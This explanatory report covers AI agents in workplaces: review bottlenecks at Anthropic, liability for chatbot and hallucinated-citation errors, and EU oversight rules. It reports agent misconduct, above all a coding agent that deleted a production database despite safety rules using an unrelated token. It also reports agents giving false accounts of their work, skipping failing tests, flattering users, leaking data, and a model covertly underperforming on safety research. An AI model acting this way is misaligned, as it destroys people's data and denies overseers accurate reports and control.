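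The theory also predicts that people will use AI less where the suitable steps are scattered. They did in the documented processes, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. The effect ranges from strong to possibly zero, depending on how close a match the researchers required. They found no reliable effect in the O*NET occupations.

Demirer and colleagues stress that these are associations. The associations are also only indirect evidence for the theory, because Anthropic's records show that people used Claude for two neighbouring tasks, but not whether one request covered both or whether anyone checked in between. A data scientist who asks for an analysis, reads it carefully and then asks for a report would look the same in the records as one who chained the two. When the researchers counted only the tasks that people mostly left to Claude, the link between neighbouring tasks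 weakened and was often no longer significant. Logs from agents would be much better evidence, because they record how many steps a single instruction set off and when a person stepped in.

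## Software teams: agents produce more than people can check

Software teams keep better logs than most offices, because programmers record every change to a program and who approved it. They have also adopted agents quickly. Anthropic found that on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Suppose the letting company's website shows the wrong due date to tenants who pay weekly. The repair goes through five steps:

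1. An engineer describes the fault and what the page should show instead.
2. An agent finds the code responsible and changes it in a separate copy of the program. Programmers call a saved set of changes a commit.
3. Tests, which are small programs, check that the website still behaves properly, for instance that a tenant who pays on Fridays sees a Friday.
4. A second engineer reads the lines that the agent added or removed, then approves them or sends them back.
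5. The company tries the change in staging, a rehearsal copy of the website, and then releases it to production, the version that tenants use.

The agent writes the code and usually runs the tests, some of which it may have written. People mostly still make the request, review the code and decide whether to release it. Reviewing all the code was practical as long as writing it took much longer than reading it.

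### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In October, Wilmers and colleagues published the company's study of its own workforce, which draws on employment records, calendars, surveys and logs of AI use.

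By August, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and 19 in the research organisation. But an engineer who runs five agents for eight hours logs 40 agent hours, whether or not the work is useful. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the study's methods, the researchers counted only sessions that an employee had started and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They also assumed that staff work 40 hours a week, so the true ratio is lower if they work longer.

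Commits per engineer also rose, to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. To see whether agents were the reason, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using agents regularly with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code after they started. But the engineers chose when to start, and someone with a big project coming up has more reason to try an agent. Wilmers and colleagues also caution, "More code does not necessarily mean better code" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

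The researchers also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by team:

| Team | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

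The engineers' figure works out at about 6.4 million words. Reading all of it would take about 420 hours, and a week has only 168. The figure covers all the text in a session, much of which never becomes part of a product, so nobody needs to read everything. But reading even a twentieth of it would take 21 hours, and checking code is slower than ordinary reading.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein notes that the study didn't examine whether idle agents matter to the business. They may not matter much, since a waiting agent costs little. But the waiting suggests that faster agents would achieve less than their speed implies, at least where people have to check the work.

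A small team shows why. Suppose five engineers each spend four hours a day on review and need half an hour per change. The number they can approve in a day is

reviewing hours ÷ hours per change = 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40

If a team's agents go from producing 30 changes a day to 60, but its engineers can review only 40, the team can release a third more than before. Doubling the agents' output again would not increase the number of releases. To release all 60 changes, the engineers would have to spend more of the day on review, cut each review to 20 minutes, or let some changes through unread.

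Anthropic has responded in part by building tools for watching agents. An automatic classifier, working from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, estimated that the share of Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) mistakenly describes this as a share of employees' time. The work includes building dashboards, writing plans for groups of agents and setting one agent to review another's output. Some employees have an agent that sorts other agents' requests, because agents are apparently bad at judging urgency; one engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about needing a juice box opened as about a bleeding finger.

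Some Anthropic employees changed jobs inside the company. A team that wrote short texts for the website, such as greetings, began using AI in the spring to write them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50 percent more likely to switch departments in a given month than in 2025.

Beginners now have a harder time getting technical jobs at Anthropic. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff, while their share in other departments hardly changed. In an April survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and about one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack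 Clark said the company wants more people with long experience because the "returns on intuition" have grown.

Those figures are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of the total. For every 100 employees at the start, about 61 were technical, 13 of them junior. A year later, there would be 300 employees, including 168 technical staff, 24 of them junior. Anthropic probably employs more junior technical people than it used to, even though any given vacancy is less likely to go to a beginner.

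Anthropic is studying itself, and it sells the agents. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing. The Guardian also noted that Anthropic might list on the stock market as early as November. Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. For these reasons, the jump in commits deserves some suspicion. Even the admission that staff cannot keep up is not obviously against the company's interest, since it also advertises how much the agents produce. Still, few other companies have measured the same people's output, meetings and agent use together, and the finding about attention does not depend on the exact numbers. Even if the estimate of engineers' reading time were ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be a full working week.

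### How an agent deleted a company's database

An agent with access to live systems can do damage while it is still working on a task, before anyone reviews its code.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment. It found a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

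To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production. Within nine seconds, the agent had deleted the production database, and the backups stored with it had become unavailable too.

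The following day, Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of who they were. His latest usable backup was three months old, so he spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

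The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model generated this answer after the event, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. More importantly, the agent deleted the volume even though PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules.

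Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports. Each of the three had made choices that contributed:

| Who | Choice | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left a powerful token in a file the agent could read | Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach |
| PocketOS | Had no recent backup of its own elsewhere | A daily copy with a different company |
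| Cursor | Had safeguards against destructive commands that did not stop this one | Blocking such commands until a person approves |
| Railway | Let programs delete a volume at once, though its website allowed 48 hours to undo | The same delay for both |
| Railway | Made the most powerful token the easiest to create | Narrow access unless the user asks for more |

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But Crane was partly right, because none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes is limited to one type of action, such as changing web addresses.

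Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. That is a little unfair to Crane, who says he did not know the token allowed that much access. But he did let an agent work in a folder without knowing what every password in it gave access to, which is probably common.

PocketOS was also lucky. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway recovered PocketOS's data from disaster backups that it keeps at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. A children's education business later asked for the same help after someone accidentally wiped data inside its database. It was told in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on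 production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. A host's backups may therefore protect customers only against the kinds of accident the host prepared for, such as fire or hardware failure.

Limited permissions and separate backups protect the company without anyone having to watch the agent. Approval takes a person's attention, and someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day will probably approve the dangerous one as well, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, so they can be undone if somebody notices within that time. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers' systems went down, but a company might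 not miss an archive of old contracts for months.

### What users complain about

Most failures are less dramatic than the one at PocketOS. *Babysitting AI Agents*, published in October 2026, collects them from 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases where the agent was not capable enough.

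They built a first list of failure categories from 120 posts that they read themselves. A language model then searched larger samples for anything missing, and the search added six categories, for a total of 23. The model then applied the list to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When its results were compared with those of human readers on 95 posts, about 95 percent of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures the readers found.

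| Kind of failure | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Departing from instructions or the plan | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Giving a false account | 17.3% | The agent reports updating 15 files but has missed one |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent makes a change that is hard to undo without asking |
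| Behaving badly towards the user | 6.8% | The agent agrees with the user against the evidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals other customers' names and bookings |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, the agent marks them to be skipped |

The PocketOS deletion would count as misjudged authority. That group also includes the opposite fault, where an agent keeps asking for permission it does not need.

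The percentages show how often people post about each kind of failure, which can differ from how often they experience it. In a follow-up, *Babysitting AI Agents* gave 73 experienced users written scenarios, each user seeing five of the 23 kinds. The kinds that came up most often on Reddit were not the ones these users had experienced most often. Unprompted recall was also unreliable. When asked for an example before seeing any scenarios, only half the users described a specific failure, and nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it.

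Users thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. Only 4 of 17 said an agent had ever gamed a goal, and 1 of 14 had experienced an information leak. The groups are small, and the low numbers could mean either that these failures are rare or that users missed them. A manager deciding how much to check needs to know which is true, but she can't find out by asking staff what has gone wrong.

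Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36 percent of answers). People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent could do. Experience usually deserves more weight, and better instructions are a reasonable remedy for an agent that over-complicates things. But restrictions seem better for actions that cannot be undone, since PocketOS already had instructions in place and they did not prevent the failure.

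### Putting a name on the code

Some organisations require a person to take responsibility for agent-written code. The best-known example is the rule for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Every contributor must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Each maintainer who passes the change along adds their own line.

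The kernel's guidance, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids agents from adding the sign-off line. The person who submits the code has to review everything the AI wrote, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. A separate line names the AI tool. The sign-off began as a statement about where code came from, and for AI-written code it is now also a promise that someone has read it.

Companies can build similar rules into their tools. When GitHub launched its coding agent in 2025, it did not let engineers approve changes they had asked the agent to make, so that one person could not request and release code that nobody else had seen. Railway lets customers queue changes, which take effect only after someone looks at the list and presses a button.

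Naming one person as responsible is most useful when an agent's work crosses departments. James Cook, a consultant at IBM, gave Aquino the example of an agent that explains the parental leave policy to an employee, calculates what she is owed, suggests dates and files the request. If she gets the wrong amount, the human resources, IT and compliance departments can each blame another. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, says in the same article that only a human can be accountable for what an AI produces. With several departments involved, the company has to choose that person before anything goes wrong.

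### What a signature means when nobody reads everything

An engineer in an earlier Anthropic study, quoted in Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, imagined "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes." An engineer can read and understand the code one Claude writes, but not the code 100 write. A rule that requires engineers to sign that they have done so encourages them to sign for code they have only skimmed. Aquino describes a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had written it. A company that relies on signatures alone could end up knowing whom to blame for each failure without preventing any.

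The usual reply is that tests and sampling can replace reading every line. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week and an engineer reads 60 of them, chosen at random. If 5 percent of the changes are faulty and she recognises a fault when she sees one, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 percent

So she will almost certainly learn that something is wrong with the agents' work in general. But if only one change in the 1,000 is faulty, she has a 6 percent chance of picking it, however much damage it could do. A team would do better to read every change that touches payments, passwords or the deletion of data, and sample from the rest.

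Checking what happens after release can help too. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the program, some written by an agent and some by hand. Park reports that people later deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates. This is encouraging, and the comparison rules out the possibility that better engineers simply use agents more. But an engineer may still give the agent the easier parts. People also delete only the bad code they notice, so an undiscovered security hole would count as good code.

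Tests have a similar weakness, because they check only what somebody thought of. They are also less useful if the agent can change them, as in the complaint about skipped tests. The letting company could have an engineer write the test for weekly tenants and give the agent no permission to edit it. Even then, an easy test will pass work that an agent could have done better. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without saying so.

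Auditors have long signed companies' accounts without examining every invoice. An auditor looks hardest where a serious error is most likely and samples elsewhere. If the accounts turn out to be wrong, she has to show that her choices were reasonable. An engineer could sign for agents' code on the same terms. She would answer for the tests she required, the changes she chose to read and the access she gave the agents, all of which she can know in full even when she cannot know all of the code.

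This works only if she has the power to make those choices. If her employer sets a target of 60 releases a day and gives her time to review only 40, the employer has decided how much goes unread, and her name on the other 20 is weak evidence that she was responsible for them.

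## An airline's chatbot and lawyers' invented citations: who answered for the errors

Inside a company, managers decide who answers for an agent's mistake. When the mistake costs a customer money or misleads a judge, a court or tribunal may have to decide instead. The best-known ruling about a company concerns a plane ticket, and the best-known rulings about professionals concern lawyers who cited court decisions that AI had invented.

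### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline gives no reduction once the trip is over.

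Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. A business can owe compensation if it carelessly tells someone something false and that person reasonably relies on it and loses money. Nobody has to have lied. Moffatt had to prove five things:

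| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty to take care | It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
| The information was false or misleading | The airline does not allow claims after travel |
| The airline was careless | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer | A customer cannot know which part of a website is right |
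| Relying on it cost money | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. The argument would not have helped Air Canada much even if a human had given the advice, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

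The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fare the chatbot had promised, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision is a fairly weak precedent. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, thought it a small step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well have been scripted. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never showed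 the tribunal. Rivers therefore did not decide whether a well-drafted clause could have protected the airline, which is probably the first defence another company's lawyers would try.

### How six invented decisions reached a New York court

Courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers support their arguments by citing them. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

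*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how a lawyer tried ChatGPT because his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He took it for a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue his side, then to supply supporting cases, and then to supply more. It generated summaries of decisions that did not exist.

Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

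The lawyers had several chances to correct the mistake:

- **15 March:** Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their filing to Schwartz without reading it.
- **11 and 12 April:** The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time because he was on vacation. In fact Schwartz was the one going away.
- **25 April:** LoDuca filed excerpts of the supposed decisions, again without asking Schwartz about them. One began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a claim over a seat on an overbooked flight.
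- **25 May:** Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions and failed to find it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the judge. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes.

Castel wrote that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool for help. The lawyers violated Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a basis in the law. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake cannot keep relying on it.

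Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he needed to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry and lying about the vacation, and that Schwartz had done so by staying silent about the case he could not find. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April. He imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm, since Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake decision.

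Moffatt and Schwartz both believed a chatbot. Moffatt won his case because customers may rely on what a company tells them, but Schwartz was fined because checking the law is part of a lawyer's job. LoDuca's position is more like that of the engineer who signs for code she has not read, although nobody had denied him the time to read what he signed.

### The High Court and the duty to check

England's High Court set out the duty more fully two years later in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together.

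In the first case, a trainee barrister drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council. She cited five decisions that did not exist and wrote that the law requires councils to house people during a review, when the statute only allows it. When the council's lawyers asked for copies of the decisions, the charity that had hired her sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the charity to pay £2,000 each.

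She denied using AI to prepare the claim. The High Court thought either she had deliberately included fake citations or she had used AI and was lying about it. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of open questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. She said nobody had checked any of her written work, but her chambers disputed her account of how they had supervised her.

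In the second case, a businessman was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. He had done legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor copied it into a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations the court received, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the 18 was attributed to the judge who was reading it. This helped persuade the High Court that the solicitor had not meant to deceive anyone, but the court still referred him to his regulator.

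Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The High Court compared this to relying on a trainee's work. Solicitors were already accountable for work that others do on their behalf, so the court needed no new theory of responsibility for AI. It also found no fault with the charity's paralegal, who had followed her supervisor's instructions.

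The judges also said that managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical measures to ensure their lawyers check citations. In future cases, courts may ask whether they took such measures.

Lawyers already had plenty of guidance. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, wrote about the New York case in October 2023, and the solicitors' regulator issued a warning a month later. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers, told barristers that misleading a court by accident would still count as incompetent and grossly negligent. The High Court concluded that publishing guidance was not enough.

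The American Bar Association took a similar position in a 2024 opinion, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Under the opinion, managers at law firms must set clear policies on AI, but the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so firms face the hard decision of how much to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida has since changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately.

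### What a database of 2,184 cases can show

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions about hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as facts. MPR News (2025) reported 206 entries in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States.

Each of the 2,184 entries requires only that a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. A few entries cover suspected AI use that nobody confirmed, and some courts only gave a warning. Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers, of which 116 record a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

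The list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and accusations that no judge ruled on, so a lawyer who quietly withdraws a bad filing may never appear in it.

American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers are not necessarily becoming more careless, because nobody knows how many filings they write with AI. If that number had grown a hundredfold since 2023, the share with invented cases would have fallen slightly even as the entries multiplied by 90. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases. The increase does show that the publicity around the New York case failed to stop the practice. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

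Banning ChatGPT would not solve the problem. Courts usually do not establish which tool a lawyer used, but roughly 30 to 40 of the entries that identify one list products sold specifically to lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading legal research tools. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer cannot assume so for any given brief.

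### Suspensions and bans in 2026

Some penalties now threaten a lawyer's career. On 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports. When a federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At the hearing she offered three other cases with similar names before admitting that she had used AI. The suspension was also for neglecting clients and owing more than $647,000 in court judgments.

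An English tribunal struck off a lawyer who had given AI-generated citations to his own regulator while it was prosecuting him. The tribunal gave very substantial weight to the fact that he had done so repeatedly (ComplexDiscovery, *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*). Another British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). In November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

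A suspension in one court can also extend to others. In June, an American appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief with hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals then extended the suspension to the immigration courts.

Lawsuits usually have a safeguard against errors, because each side has good reason to look for the other's mistakes. It failed in a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, where both sides cited invented cases. *A Pox On Everyone’s House* (Embry, 2026) reports that the judge disqualified all four lawyers. Vaquill AI's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* adds that one lawyer on each side had used AI without verifying the results, and the judge barred those two from the district for two years. Their local colleagues had not reviewed the filings.

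Many of these penalties partly punish what the lawyer did after someone noticed the error. In February an American appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers in November but spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In Maine, a judge ordered a lawyer to take a course and set up clear procedures at her firm, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports. Such leniency gives lawyers a good reason to own up quickly, but it also keeps the penalty for not checking fairly low.

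Clients can also suffer for their lawyers' mistakes with AI. A New York judge ended a case because a lawyer had filed false AI citations, which penalized the client as well as the lawyer. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

### Deloitte's refund

When a dispute doesn't go to court, the customer may have to find the error and ask for a refund. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. The report contained invented quotations from a Federal Court judge and cited nonexistent academic papers, according to the newsletter writer dustincoledata in *Why do AI models hallucinate*. Deloitte refunded part of its fee that year. No court ruled on who was at fault, because the department had a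 contract with Deloitte and could raise the matter with the firm directly.

This was much simpler than a lawsuit because the department did not have to prove which consultant had used AI or whether anyone had read the footnotes. But a refund only returns money paid for the report. If officials had changed a policy because of an invented finding, the people affected would have had no contract with Deloitte and no share in the refund.

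Other consulting firms have since had similar trouble. In May 2026 EY withdrew a report in which 16 of 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken, and in June KPMG withdrew one after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. These firms sell their reputation for careful work, so the publicity probably hurt them more than a refund would have, but that risk evidently did not lead every team to check its citations.

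### Who had a reason to check

| | Air Canada's chatbot | Lawyers' invented citations | Deloitte's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid or lost something | The airline | The lawyers, and sometimes their firm or client | Deloitte, in part |
| Who settled it | A tribunal | Judges and professional regulators | The two parties to the contract |
| Who has to notice the error | A customer willing to make a claim | The opponent or the judge | The client or an outside reader |
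| How far the penalty can go | The customer's loss, plus interest and fees | Suspension, a ban or, in extreme cases, prison | A refund of the whole fee |

Air Canada had the best chance of preventing the error, since one correction would have fixed the answer for every later customer. But its financial incentive to look for such errors depends on how many customers claim compensation. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer and each loses C$650. If all of them claim, the company owes C$650,000. If only 20 persist as Moffatt did, it owes C$13,000, which may be less than it costs to test the chatbot properly. A regulator that could act for all 1,000 customers would give the company more reason to test it.

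A lawyer's calculation has the same form. Checking saves her money if

chance of an invented case × chance that someone notices × penalty > cost of checking

Suppose a lawyer needs two hours, worth $600, to look up the citations in a brief. Suppose also that a tenth of such briefs contain an invented case, and that someone notices half of those. With a penalty of $3,000, her expected penalty for skipping the check is 0.1 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $150, so she would be better off not checking. The penalty would have to exceed $12,000 before checking saved her money. A suspension that costs her $50,000 in lost work raises the expected loss to $2,500, well above the $600 she would spend on checking.

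But she can act only on her own estimate of the chances. Schwartz thought ChatGPT could not invent a case. For a lawyer who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 million. Heavier penalties have very little effect on someone who does not expect an error, whether because she has never heard of the problem or because she trusts the research tool she pays for.

Ignorance is becoming a less plausible explanation for these errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one American judge wrote that it is "no longer an excuse" when he fined a lawyer $1,000. Misplaced trust in another person better explains several of the cases. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, the London charity trusted its barrister, and the solicitor in the bank case trusted his client. Each had a duty to check the work but assumed it was sound. After the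 ruling against it, the charity told its staff to check every citation from every barrister. That does more to prevent errors than a larger fine would, because it makes someone responsible for checking before the filing goes out.

The possibility of a refund gives a supplier a reason to check its citations only if the client is likely to check them too. A department that commissions a report could make the last payment conditional on an independent check of the citations. It would have to pay for a few days of a researcher's time, but that would add little to the price of a report that costs A$439,000.

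Software can do the easiest part of checking a citation, finding out whether the case exists, in seconds. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that detects hallucinations. Checking a citation to a real case takes more work. In the claim against the bank, 27 of the 45 citations were to genuine decisions, but many of those decisions did not contain the words quoted from them or support the argument. A lawyer would have had to read them to catch these errors.

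## European rules on human oversight, and tests of whether oversight works

The European Union's 2024 AI Act tries to prevent some errors by requiring human oversight, which means that a person must be able to understand, correct or stop what an AI system does. Oversight only helps if that person notices when the system is wrong, and several recent experiments give reason to doubt that people do.

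Suppose a letting company in Dublin advertises for a lettings assistant and receives 300 applications. It has bought software in which an agent reads each CV, scores it from 0 to 100 and lists the ten best. A recruiter invites five of those ten to interview, and the head of lettings picks one.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. In Dublin the software company is the provider and the letting company is the deployer. The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The rest are in the eight areas listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which include policing, border control, education and employment. The employment entry covers software that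 filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

Article 14 is mostly about design. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver a system whose overseers can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
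- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the deployer, here the letting company, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The company must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

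So the software has to let the recruiter open any of the 300 CVs and overrule its score, and the company has to make sure she has the skill and permission to do so. "Support" arguably includes enough time, though the article does not mention time. Neither article requires anyone to read every application or approve every rejection. The Act comes closest to that for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

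None of this binds the letting company yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but a July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The same law softened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

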